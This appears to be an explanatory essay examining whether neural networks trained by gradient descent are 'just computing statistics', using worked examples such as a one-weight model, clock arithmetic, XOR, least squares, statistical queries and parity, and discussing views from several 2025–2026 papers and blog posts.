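# Is a model trained by gradient descent "just computing statistics"?

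## What "just computing statistics" can mean, and how gradient descent works

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers from examples. Nearly all networks in use today, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained by some version of gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the numbers to reduce the network's error on the examples. Because this procedure works with errors and averages, many critics call the result just a statistical model. Others answer that the corrections can produce a working method for the task inside the network, such as a method for adding numbers, and that "statistics" is then a poor description of what the trained program does.

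Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) give a recent version of the critical view in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from May. They object to the statement that nobody knows how networks work. They argue that people designed and built these systems, and know both what the systems are for and which mathematical function they should approximate. The blogger kripken (2026), who disagrees with them, quotes their blunter claim that networks, "as turbo-charged statistical models", "can only but provide correlations". (A correlation measures how far two quantities vary together.) The linguist Emily Bender, who with Timnit Gebru and others coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models in 2021, similarly proposes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that LLMs are "modeling the distribution of word forms in text" rather than reasoning.

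These statements could be about how a network is trained, what kind of answer it returns, or how it arrives at that answer. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the mechanics.

### Weights, loss and gradient

A network consists of layers of simple units. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Designers choose how the units are connected but not the weights, because an LLM can have billions or even trillions of them and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers have no idea how to pick good values in advance. Training therefore starts from random weights.

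The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed by a tiny amount and the others stayed fixed. Gradient descent changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, calculates the gradient again at the new weights, and repeats. Each change is called an update, and the engineer sets its scale with a number called the step size. The training path is the sequence of weight settings from the random start to the end of training.

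A model with one weight shows all of this. Let the model be y = wx, and let the training data consist of a single point, x = 2 and y = 6. The model's output at that point is 2w, so with squared error the loss is (2w − 6)². Its slope is 8(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.05, each update subtracts 0.05 times the slope from w:

| w | Output for x = 2 | Loss | Slope | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
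| 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 12.96 | −14.4 | 1.92 |
| 1.92 | 3.84 | 4.67 | −8.64 | 2.352 |
| 2.352 | 4.704 | 1.68 | −5.18 | 2.611 |

Every update removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3, so after t updates the weight w equals 3 − 3 × 0.6ᵗ. With enough updates, w gets arbitrarily close to 3.

Critics often call this procedure blind, and in one sense they are right. The move from 0 to 1.2 used only the slope at w = 0 and the step size. The update rule contains no description of the task ("find the number that turns 2 into 6"), and it doesn't compute the loss at the new weight before moving there. With a step size of 0.3, the same rule takes w from 0 to 7.2, then to −2.88, then to 11.232, further from 3 each time, and nothing in the rule stops this. The updates are not random, though. The slope is negative whenever w is below 3 and positive whenever w is above it, so every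 update is in the right direction even when it is the wrong size.

With more than one training point, the loss is the average of the squared errors, and the slope becomes 2(wA − B), where A is the average of x² over the data and B is the average of xy. Only these two averages affect the training path, so two data sets with no points in common produce the same path from the same start if they have the same A and B. B measures how x and y vary together, like a textbook correlation but without subtracting the means and rescaling. For this model, the claim that training takes only correlations from the data is therefore close to literally true.

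In a network with several layers, the gradient is still an average over examples (in practice usually a small batch), but the quantity being averaged depends on the current weights. As the weights change, training uses different averages of the same data.

### What the claim can mean

The one-weight example illustrates the *statistics in training* sense. A statistic is a number computed from data, such as an average, a frequency or a correlation, and each weight update comes from averages over data. Nobody disputes this, and kripken, who argues against the preprint, grants that LLMs use statistics during training and often afterwards.

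*Statistics in the output* concerns what the model returns. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In Millière and Buckner's example, a model that receives "To be or not to" might give the highest probability to "be". Language models are built to do this, so the claim is again true, but we learn very little from it about how a model gets its probabilities. A program that adds two numbers could also return a distribution, by giving their sum probability 1. Older language models got their probabilities by counting n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. To predict the word after "not to", such a model looks up how often each word followed "not to" in its text and divides by the total. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these models "purely statistical" and contrasts them with neural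 networks, which learn a probability function and can give distributions for sequences absent from the training data. Both kinds of model return a probability distribution, so the contrast must be in how they compute it.

*Statistics in the running model* is the sense that people disagree about. It is the claim that the trained model answers by weighing remembered frequencies or similarities, without carrying out the steps of the task. An n-gram model clearly works this way. For LLMs, Millière and Buckner distinguish two versions of the claim. The crude version is that the model repeats its training text, which they reject because LLMs demonstrably produce text that is absent from their training data. The more careful version is that the model interpolates, meaning that it handles inputs that resemble its training examples in some relevant way and becomes unreliable on inputs that don't.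 Sceptics support this version with cases where a superficial change in the wording of a problem makes performance collapse. Whether it is right is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between two networks, or between two tasks in the same network.

The three claims can be true or false separately. The one-weight model learns from averages, but once w has reached 3, it turns an input of 1,000 into 3,000 by multiplying, without using its single training point. It therefore uses statistics in training but not when it runs. The example favors the network's defenders, because a person chose the multiplication by writing y = wx and gradient descent only found the 3. In a network with millions of weights, the wiring determines much less of the procedure. A programmer can also write a program that finds the stored example most similar to a new input and copies its answer. That program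 works entirely by similarity, although it wasn't trained by gradient descent and doesn't return probabilities.

So the fact that training computes statistics does not settle whether the running model is "just computing statistics". Millière and Buckner describe a closely related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The critics could still be right, because a network trained on averages may well end up as a system that weighs similarities.

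### What the other side claims

The reply to the critics also has stronger and weaker versions, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest version of the reply is that gradient descent can build a task algorithm into the weights. A task algorithm is a procedure that uses the task's structure to get the right answer for every input. A heuristic, by contrast, is a rule that gives the right answer, or part of it, on a limited range of inputs. The writer Ted Chiang, quoted by kripken, illustrates why a task algorithm might come out of data. The best way to compress a text file of a million worked sums would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could then reproduce every sum in the file and do any other sum. So a network described as compressed data could be either a table or a calculator. But the illustration is only about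 the best compression, and gives no reason to think that gradient descent finds it. Finding out whether it does requires examining trained networks. This version of the reply is also fully compatible with blindness, since it is about the trained network and not how it was made.

A stronger version of the claim is that the structure of the task determines the path of the descent. In the one-weight example, the slope 8(w − 3) contains the ratio of 6 to 2, so the relation between input and output determines every step. The claim is trivial in this form, because training data affect every fitted model. It is more informative if a general fact about the task, such as that the hours on a clock run in a circle, determines which procedure forms in the network or the order in which its parts appear. Someone who knew that fact could then predict the procedure or the order before training began.

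The boldest version treats the sequence of updates itself as the execution of an algorithm. The update rule in the example can be rewritten so that w becomes w + 0.2 × (6 − 2w). Each update multiplies the current guess by 2, subtracts the result from 6, and adds a fifth of the difference to the guess. Repeating this procedure computes 6 divided by 2 without ever directly dividing one by the other. With 10 in place of 6, the same procedure ends at 5. Training therefore carries out a division step by step, but the trained model cannot divide and only multiplies its input by the stored quotient, 3.

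Evidence about the path is thus separate from evidence about the finished weights. Almost any process that settles down can be described as "computing the place where it settles", so the description alone tells us little. To make a substantial claim about a large network, a defender of the boldest version would have to match the intermediate weight settings to the steps of a definite procedure, and show that the match still holds when the data change, as it does here when 10 replaces 6.

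### Addition on a clock with seven hours

Much of the research on this question uses modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a 7-hour clock numbered 0 to 6, five hours plus four hours makes nine, which is two hours past a full turn, so the answer is 2. There are 49 ordered pairs of hours, each with one right answer. The task suits the question because, as *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) points out, a deterministic operation defines the relation between inputs and answers, with no underlying probability distribution, and the full set of cases is finite. The simplest statistics are also useless in the full table, because either number alone gives no information about the answer; both are needed. For example, each of the seven answers occurs exactly once among the pairs that begin with 5.

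Suppose that 30 of the 49 pairs serve as training data and the other 19 stay hidden, 5 + 4 among them. Consider three programs:

- a lookup table, which stores the 30 answers and prints 0 for any other pair;
- a similarity rule, which finds the training pair whose numbers are closest to the new ones and copies its answer;
- a true adder, which adds the two numbers and subtracts 7 if the sum is 7 or more.

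All three get every training pair right, the similarity rule because the closest match to a training pair is the pair itself. For 5 + 4, the table prints 0, the similarity rule might copy the answer from 5 + 3 and print 1, and only the adder prints the correct answer, 2. Copying from a pair one step away always fails on this task, because changing one of the numbers by an hour changes the sum by an hour.

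A similarity rule does better if it averages the answers of the four pairs one step away, assuming all four are in the training data. For 5 + 4, the neighbouring answers are 1, 1, 3 and 3, which average to 2, the right answer. For 3 + 3, they are 5, 5, 0 and 0, which average to 2.5, but the right answer is 6. The rule fails when the neighbouring sums fall on both sides of the point where the clock returns to 0, and works otherwise. This makes it a heuristic in the sense above, so a few correct answers among the 19 hidden pairs would not be enough to identify an adder.

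How well a similarity rule works also depends on what counts as close. Multiplying the numbers 1 to 6 on the seven-hour clock has the same structure as adding on a six-hour clock, because the numbers can be relabelled to turn one table into the other. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* reports that a simple layered network handles such pairs of tasks alike if it has an embedding layer, a trainable table that gives each symbol its own list of numbers. Without that layer, the network generalised on modular addition, meaning that it gave correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data, but it failed completely on modular multiplication. This suggests that the simpler network depended on the ordinary order of the numbers, which is helpful for addition but misleading for multiplication.

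A kernel machine answers with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples, and networks early in training behave approximately like one. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that during this phase a model that treats the numbers as interchangeable labels can get a small error over all pairs of a modular addition task only if its training data include at least a constant fraction of them. They also proved that certain two-layer networks with no training error and limited weight size generalise well from substantially fewer pairs, and that gradient descent with a small penalty on weight size can find such networks. The difference matters for large clocks, where a constant fraction of the table is a very large number of pairs. For a table of 49 with 30 pairs known, the theorem does not distinguish between the three programs.

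Training error does not determine which solution a network has learned either, since a single network can have identical scores on its training data at two points in training and behave quite differently on other data. *Grokking* (2022) describes networks that trained on half of the table for division on a 97-hour clock. They fitted that half while their answers on the rest stayed at chance level, and long afterwards accuracy on the rest sometimes began to climb towards perfect. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) also reports generalisation long after training accuracy has reached 100 per cent. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the change typically comes with a fall in the network's internal complexity and is hard to explain on a deflationary account of networks.

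High accuracy on hidden pairs rules out the lookup table but doesn't show which procedure the network uses instead. Researchers have had to examine the networks' internals to find out. Even then, it remains to be explained why training led to that procedure, since a table and an adder that are both perfect on the 30 training pairs have the same training error. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats this as a selection problem, asking which weight settings the training algorithm itself favors when many fit the data.

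## Arguments from how a model was trained

In much of the dispute, nobody looks inside a trained network. Both sides agree that people choose the architecture, the data and the loss, and that gradient descent finds the weights. They try to infer from these facts what the trained network must be.

### From known parts to a statistical whole

Guest and colleagues set out the critics' inference in detail in a preprint. They criticize "mysterianism", the view that nobody can understand the human mind, and consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply that view to machines that people have built.

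Their argument starts from what a network's designers know, namely its parts, its purpose and the function it should approximate. A single unit does roughly what logistic regression does, a standard and well-understood statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up weighted inputs and a constant, then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. They suggest that anyone who understands one such unit already understands hundreds or thousands of them. If that is right, the whole network is a very large statistical model, and the only unknown part is "the data compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model". A network would then be like a database, which stores data and has no understanding of the world. Alon Zakai, the Google software engineer who blogs as kripken and has a doctorate in neural computation, quotes these last passages of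 the preprint in a reply.

The argument does not require anyone to predict what a network will do. Guest and colleagues point out that pendulums and databases also behave in ways that people cannot predict or control, yet experts still understand them. One of their examples is the double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from the end of another. It moves chaotically, although its equations are well known.

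Writers who find networks puzzling accept much of this. The philosopher Chirimuuta says networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so many features of their internal workings. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) agrees that a single neuron does nothing surprising or mysterious. But it quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic who say they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly and still do not know why it leads to the behaviour they see.

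### One unit and many

The step from one unit to many is the weak one, and a clock with only two hours, 0 and 1, is enough to show it. On this clock 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, because two hours make a full turn. Suppose that a single logistic unit receives the two numbers a and b, computes ua + vb + c, and answers 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. The four sums then require the following:

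- c < 0
- v + c > 0
- u + c > 0
- u + v + c < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives u + v + 2c > 0, so u + v + c is greater than −c. Since c is negative, −c is positive, so u + v + c must also be positive, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights meets all the conditions, so no amount of training can make a single unit add on this clock.

Three units can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, a and b, is 1, and 0 otherwise. The first unit computes a + b, and the second computes a + b − 1, with any negative result replaced by 0. The third subtracts twice the second result from the first. If both inputs are 0, the first two units give 0 and 0, and the answer is 0. If one input is 1, they give 1 and 0, and the answer is 1. If both are 1, they give 2 and 1, and the answer is 2 − 2 = 0. Replacing negative numbers with 0 makes this possible. Antikythera's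 *Learning*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, explains that a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so extra layers would achieve nothing without such a step.

Zakai relies on two much more general results. A network with at least one intermediate layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function to any precision, and a large enough network that runs in a loop can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Logistic regression can do neither, and according to Zakai it cannot even identify the legal moves in chess.

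These results count against the claim that networks "can only but provide correlations", since networks with the right weights can do more. They count less against the claim that we understand networks. Anyone who has the weights of the three-unit adder can work out what it does, and Guest and colleagues could say that a larger network only takes longer. Zakai thinks the two sides use "understanding" differently, and he does not call the preprint's use wrong. He compares networks to billiard balls. In one sense, knowing how a single ball moves is enough to understand any number of them, but physicists learned much more when they worked out statistical mechanics, the theory of how large collections of particles behave.

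### Marr's middle level

Zakai describes what is missing using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level is the task a system performs. The algorithmic level is how it represents information and the steps it takes. The implementation level is the physical machinery, or the code that runs on it. A network's designers know the task and the machinery, but Zakai argues that this leaves the algorithm unknown.

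The lookup table, the similarity rule and the true adder for the seven-hour clock all serve the same task and could run on the same computer. They differ only in their algorithms. In Zakai's example, someone has to beat a chess program with money at stake. If the program looks three moves ahead, the opponent can set up a threat that takes four. If it relies on memorised positions, the opponent can play a few odd moves that take it outside its memory, and it will blunder. Knowing that the program plays chess, or having access to the computer it runs on, doesn't help the opponent much.

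The same data can produce different networks, which counts against the possible reply that the middle level of a network is only stored data. Zakai notes that larger networks trained on the same chess games often play better. A network that cannot store all its data must compress them, and there are many ways to do so. A chess network might judge a board by adding up the values of the pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook. This compresses the games drastically, because it treats all boards with the same pieces as equivalent. It also determines how the network judges boards missing from the data. Zakai also imagines a database of chess positions that, when a position is missing, tries every sequence of two moves and looks up the results. A user who sees only the answers can't tell how much came from the data and how much from the search.

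So even a network that "houses data" has an algorithm, and someone has to find out which. But at Marr's middle level, simple methods also count as algorithms, including memorising examples and averaging the answers of similar ones. The reply shows that the critics have not established what the network does, but it gives no reason to expect anything better than a similarity rule.

### From "can represent" to "will learn"

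The results about computing power show which weight settings exist, but not whether training reaches them. A person chose the weights that make the three-unit adder work. Zakai concedes that networks can implement any algorithm only in principle, because a particular network may be too small and it is an open question whether training searches the whole space of algorithms. He also accepts, as one hypothesis among others, that LLMs rely on vast amounts of data and do only some statistics on top.

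The first result also gives no reason to think that a network adds numbers rather than looking up their sums, because approximating a function only means matching its outputs, and a large enough lookup table can do that for any function on a finite set of inputs. The second result does concern procedures, but it depends on the network's size and how long it can run. For each algorithm and problem size, some network is large enough to run the algorithm. A transformer, the usual design for LLMs, cannot loop within a single pass, which limits how much it can compute before it returns a token. Reasoning models can compute for longer by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back in.

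In a footnote, Zakai argues against the critics that if LLMs only do statistics, and LLMs can implement any algorithm, then all algorithms would be statistics. Since that is absurd, he concludes that one of the two premises must be false. But both can be true, because training might produce only statistical algorithms even if LLMs are able to implement others. Zakai acknowledges this gap and says that nobody has proved whether training leads only to statistical algorithms.

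He also raises the possibility that extremely large networks never get stuck at an imperfect solution, in which case training would always find the best algorithm eventually. But if "best" means the lowest training loss, the lookup table ties with the true adder, so training could end at either even if this were proved.

Some critics argue that if neural networks can approximate anything, we learn nothing about language from their success with it. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes this objection, which compares networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles with which the astronomer Ptolemy predicted the motions of the planets around the Earth. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so fitting a planet's path with them doesn't show how the planet really moves. Futrell and Mahowald reject the critics' conclusion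 about language, but the objection is right that a good fit alone is limited evidence of how something works.

Another argument starts from what the designers asked for. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that we should not be surprised that we cannot explain the network's answers, because we gave it examples that are not expressed as rules and asked for the most statistically efficient route rather than the most elegant one. This attributes too much to the loss, which in its basic form scores only the outputs, so two routes to the same outputs get the same score. The blogger segyges more accurately describes gradient descent as a search in which the person running it knows the problem, and knows that the computer has found some solution, but not what the solution is.

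Writers draw opposite conclusions from similar facts about training. Guest and colleagues infer that experts already understand networks, whereas *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* infers that anyone looking for an explanation will always be disappointed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a third position, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They want these explanations to be falsifiable, so researchers have to test them on actual networks.

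### Trained to predict, so only predicting?

Some critics argue that because LLMs begin their training by learning to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all they do. This is the redescription fallacy, since it confuses the training objective with a description of the system. Millière and Buckner point out that the argument also leaves out later stages of training, in which developers optimise the model for other things, such as following instructions and giving answers that people prefer.

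The confusion about the objective is the more important mistake for the question of statistics. Later training changes the objective but still adjusts the weights in response to data, so a critic could call both stages "statistics". The confusion would remain even if developers stopped after the first stage. An adder and a lookup table can both predict the token after "5 + 4 =", so "predicts the next token" describes them equally well.

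Millière and Buckner accept some arguments from a model's design and training. The design of a transformer sets provable limits on what it can compute, and the training data plausibly constrain what it can learn. Sceptics can also often explain an impressive ability by looking at the data. If an LLM has trained on thousands of chess games, its ability to produce plausible chess moves is not very mysterious. Finding those games in the data is a good reason to doubt that the model works out its moves, but it doesn't rule this out, because a model would also need examples to learn to work them out.

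Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call linguists' version of the argument the String Statistics Strawman in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a response to commentaries on their earlier article. According to this argument, language is a formal system that generates sentences from structures, while language models, like the older n-gram models, are statistical models trained on strings of words. Linguists have known since Noam Chomsky's 1957 work that the surface statistics of strings do not capture such a system, so, the argument goes, language models do not model language.

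Chomsky's evidence was a pair of sentences, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Only the first is grammatical, but presumably neither had ever been used, so he expected any statistical model to rule out both as equally remote from English. Part of his point still holds for neural networks, in that a sentence's probability is not the same thing as its grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2, an early LLM, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence is 64 times less probable because its words are rarer. The model may still have learned grammar, since the probability of a sentence depends on grammar, word frequency, length and much else.

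The string argument fails because being trained on strings does not imply being able to represent only strings. Futrell and Mahowald compare it to the inference that people, who learn language from sound, can only represent patterns of sound. They also note that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. A small grammar for brackets is an example. It starts with "()" and then, with equal probability, either stops or puts another pair of brackets around the whole string and repeats the choice. The string "()" has probability 1/2, "(())" has 1/4 and "((()))" has 1/8, while every unbalanced string has probability 0. The grammar defines a probability distribution over strings using a rule that applies to its own output. An n-gram model cannot do the same for brackets of every depth, because it predicts each symbol from a fixed number of preceding symbols. Far enough into a run of closing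 brackets, those symbols are all closing brackets, so the model has no information about how many opening brackets there were.

The bracket grammar is hand-made, so it proves only that the critics' inference is invalid. Futrell and Mahowald likewise say that networks can in principle implement rich generative systems, but that whether a given network does is an empirical question. They believe today's models do represent hierarchical structure, but they base this on experiments, not on the argument about strings.

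### The comparison with evolution

Scott Alexander makes the same point by comparing models to humans in his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution optimised humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a mathematics problem thinks about the order of operations and carrying the one, not about reproduction. By the same reasoning, a model trained to predict the next token need not contain anything that looks like "this token usually follows that one". He cites an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. In Alexander's account, the model represents quantities such as the running character count as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

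Alexander admits that the analogy is "slightly off", since evolution corresponds more closely to the companies that design AI systems than to the training itself. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. This learning is the proper counterpart of next-token prediction, and he thinks it works mainly by predicting the next sensory input. The corrected comparison fits better but is less persuasive, because the neuroscientific theory that brains learn mainly by prediction is less certain than the fact that evolution shaped humans.

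Evolution also differs from gradient descent in how it makes changes. Natural selection keeps or drops whole variants that already exist. In the one-weight model with w = 0, a selection procedure might try 0.5 and −0.5, find losses of 25 and 49, and keep the first. Gradient descent doesn't need to try either, because the slope of −24 at w = 0 means that a small increase in w lowers the loss. In a network with a million weights, selection keeps or drops all of a variant's weights together, while the gradient gives a separate direction and size of change for each weight.

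This difference could support either side. Because the loss affects every weight at every update, a network may fit its objective more closely than human thought fits reproduction. We could then infer more about the network from its objective than the analogy suggests. But gradient descent also computes a direction of change for all the parts of a network at once, which may make it easier to build a procedure with many cooperating parts. Experiments that evolve networks instead of training them by gradient descent bear on this directly.

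The analogy shows that an optimisation process can produce something whose workings do not resemble the criterion it was optimised for, but it does not show that this has happened in a particular network. We already know that people carry the one when they add, but whether the network does something similar is in dispute.

### Adding, or just predicting the sum?

A more radical reply is that there is often nothing to argue about. *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers claims in which X is something impressive, such as understanding concepts, and Y is something mundane, such as predicting tokens. In computer science, task X reduces to task Y if any program that solves Y can be used to solve X without much more time, memory or other resources than solving Y takes. The post argues that if X and Y reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask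 which of them a machine is really doing.

Suppose a program always predicts the right token after "5 + 4 =" and every other sum on the seven-hour clock. Someone could add by typing the numbers into the program and reading off the token, or predict the token by giving the numbers to an adder. Neither takes much extra work, so it seems pointless to insist that the program only predicts and does not add.

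But the post's criterion compares tasks, while the dispute over whether the running model is computing statistics is about procedures. Although a table of all 49 sums looks up its answers and a true adder calculates them, both perform the same task, so the criterion cannot distinguish them. For a clock this small, the difference may not matter in practice.

The definition allows a second program to help. When the table holds only the 30 training sums, the criterion is uninformative unless that program is restricted. Adding on this clock is so easy that an unrestricted program could do the sum without the table. Addition would then "reduce" to reading the table, even though the table contributed nothing. If the program may only translate questions into the table's format and read out the answers, the reduction fails, because 5 + 4 is not in the table.

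There are 10⁴⁰ ordered pairs of whole numbers with up to 20 digits, so a lookup table with a trillion sums would cover only one pair in 10²⁸. No table of realistic size can replace a program that adds column by column, as children learn to do at school. That program needs only the 200 sums of two digits, with or without a carried one, and looks up one sum for each of up to 20 columns. These sums are a small lookup table, but the program is an adder because of how it reuses them and passes on the carry. Finding some memorised facts in a network would therefore not show that the network only looks up memorised facts.

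An adder of limited size also fails eventually. A comment on *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* notes that no desktop computer can add numbers with 10²⁰⁰ digits, and that statements about what a computer does always assume a normal range of conditions. Comparing a table with an adder therefore requires specifying the range of inputs and the amount of memory. The two are interchangeable on the seven-hour clock, but not on 20-digit numbers if the table has a trillion entries.

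Another commenter objects that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly. When they match only partly, describing a system as doing one task or the other leads to different predictions about unusual cases. One example in the discussion is a video game engine that uses shortcuts to reproduce the typical look of light. Describing it as a simulator of light works for ordinary scenes but misleads for scenes full of reflective and translucent materials. Likewise, the question "is it really adding?" is meaningful because the answer predicts what the network will do with sums outside its training data.

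### One process, several origins

If a person types the weights of the three-unit adder into one network, and gradient descent arrives at the same weights in another, the two networks run identically. Whatever is true of the process in one is true in the other, so whether that process is statistical can't be determined just from whether the weights were learned from averages or designed by a person.

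The same training setup can also lead to different processes. The networks that learned division modulo 97 had the same architecture, data and training objective before and after they generalised, so a description of their setup fits both stages.

Arguments made before examining a trained network can settle little beyond what it cannot compute. No single logistic unit can add on the two-hour clock, and a transformer has comparable limits for harder problems. Within such limits, a network could have learned a table, a similarity rule or an adder. All three are compatible with both the critics' premise that it was only trained to predict and the defenders' premise that it could run any algorithm.

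## What theory says a gradient can take from the data

Theorems about the update rule can establish more than arguments from a network's purpose or design, because they show which properties of the data can affect the weights. For networks, those properties depend on details such as how finely the computer rounds the gradient and how many examples it averages in each update.

### Least squares and beyond

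A linear model extends y = wx to several inputs, with a weight for each. With half the average squared error as the loss, each update is

w ← w − η(Σw − b)

where w lists the weights and η is the step size. Σ is a table of the average product of every pair of inputs, and b lists the average product of each input with the correct output. As in the one-weight model, training takes nothing else from the data. Statisticians have fitted models to these averages since the early nineteenth century under the name of least squares.

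The averages also determine what the model learns first. Suppose two inputs, A and B, do not vary together, and the average of the square is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. (These numbers are the eigenvalues of Σ, the factors by which it scales an error in each weight.) With η = 0.5, each update multiplies the error in A's weight by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the error in B's weight by 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. After ten updates, 0.1% of the error remains in A's weight and 60% in B's. The error in B's weight takes 135 updates to fall to 0.1%. Stopping training early therefore produces a model that relies too little on B, even if the correct weights are equal.

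Given enough updates, the weights settle where Σw = b. Training therefore solves a set of simultaneous equations, much as it carried out a division in the one-weight model, but the trained model only multiplies and adds. Training can also miss a perfect relationship between x and y. For example, if the data are the four points x = −2, −1, 1 and 2 with y = x², the average of xy is (−8 − 1 + 1 + 8)/4 = 0, the same as if y were 0 at all four points. When the model y = wx is trained, w therefore goes through the same values in both cases and ends at 0.

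Adding layers does not by itself make the gradient depend on more averages of the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step such as replacing negative numbers with 0. The smallest example has two weights, y = uvx. Its gradient still depends on the data only through the averages of x² and xy. If both averages are 1, and training starts at u = v = 0.01 with a step size of 0.2, the product uv is 0.004 after 10 updates, 0.13 after 20 and 0.92 after 30. Under some simplifying assumptions, deep linear networks with several inputs and outputs learn the relationships between them one at a time, strongest first. A long plateau followed by rapid improvement therefore does not show that a network has learned from anything more than these averages.

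A nonlinear unit does bring in new averages of the data. Let the model be y = v × max(0, x − t), which responds only to inputs above a threshold t, and start from v = 0 and t = 0. The slope for v now depends on the average of y × max(0, x). For the four points with y = x², this is (1 × 1 + 4 × 2)/4 = 2.25, so v starts to grow and the model picks up part of the relationship that the linear model missed. If t were 1, the average would be 1, and only the point x = 2 would contribute. Training adjusts t as well as v, so earlier updates determine which average of the same four points the next update uses.

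### Statistical queries

The computer scientist Michael Kearns defined a class of learning algorithms that work in much this way. In a statistical query, the algorithm chooses a function of an input and its correct output, with values between −1 and 1. It receives the function's average over the source of the data, accurate to within some tolerance τ. It can choose its next function based on earlier answers, but it never has access to individual examples. The slope for each weight is an average of this kind if the computer limits how much one example can contribute. If gradient descent could do no more than make statistical queries, "just statistics" would have a precise meaning as a description of training.

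Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a batch of examples. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved that SGD with any batch size can learn whatever statistical queries can, given a suitably designed model. It can learn nothing more when the batches are large and the gradients are coarsely rounded, but when the rounding is fine enough, it can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples, including one that inspects them individually.

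For example, suppose a batch has 1,000 examples and the function is 1 for examples with some property and 0 for the rest. Exchanging one example changes the average by at most 0.001, while random batches typically differ from the true average by up to about 0.016. If the computer rounds much more coarsely than that, the result contains no information about which 1,000 examples were in the batch, and a statistical query would work just as well. The theorem requires the batch size times the square of the rounding unit to exceed a quantity that grows slowly with the numbers of weights and updates. If the rounding unit is smaller than 1/(8 × 1,000), or 0.000125, the computer can recover the exact number of examples with the property, and thirteen binary digits are enough for this. Abbe and colleagues leave open what happens when the rounding unit is between these two limits.

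An algorithm can reconstruct a complete example from averages alone if they give exact counts. Suppose that each example, with its label, is a string of bits. If 400 of the 1,000 strings in a batch begin with 1, the algorithm picks 1 as its first bit with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In a fresh batch, it looks only at strings that begin with the chosen bit and picks the second bit in the same way. Eventually, a batch will usually contain exactly one string with the chosen beginning. For each later position, the algorithm then counts the strings with this beginning that have a 1 there. Each count is 1 or 0 and equals the string's bit in that position, so the algorithm can read the rest of the string from the counts. The result is a random example from the source, and the expected number of batches grows only in proportion to the length of the string.

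Averaging a gradient over many examples does not necessarily remove the information about individual ones. How far this applies to ordinary training is less clear. Abbe and colleagues note that engineers often train deep networks with few digits of precision, which favours the critics' description. Their proof that SGD can simulate arbitrary algorithms also uses specially built networks, with a nonlinear function chosen for the purpose, so it does not establish what SGD does on a standard network.

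### Parity

Parity functions show most clearly what an algorithm loses if it has only approximate averages. A parity function depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of positions in an n-bit string is even or odd. Addition on the two-hour clock is the parity of two bits. The algebra is easier with +1 in place of 0 and −1 in place of 1, because the parity is then the product of the bits in the hidden positions.

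The product of the parities of two different sets, S and T, depends only on the bits that belong to exactly one of the sets. A bit in both sets appears twice and contributes 1, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Flipping one of the remaining bits changes the sign of the product, so the inputs form pairs whose products cancel. If all inputs are equally likely, the average product is therefore 0, which means that the two parities agree on exactly half of the inputs. A guess that contains 49 of 50 hidden positions scores no better than a coin toss, so its score doesn't show that it is nearly right.

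Cleverly chosen queries don't help much either. The parities are uncorrelated with one another, so if a function stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation of τ or more with it. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ parities, and with a tolerance of τ = 0.001, one query can separate at most a million of them from the rest.

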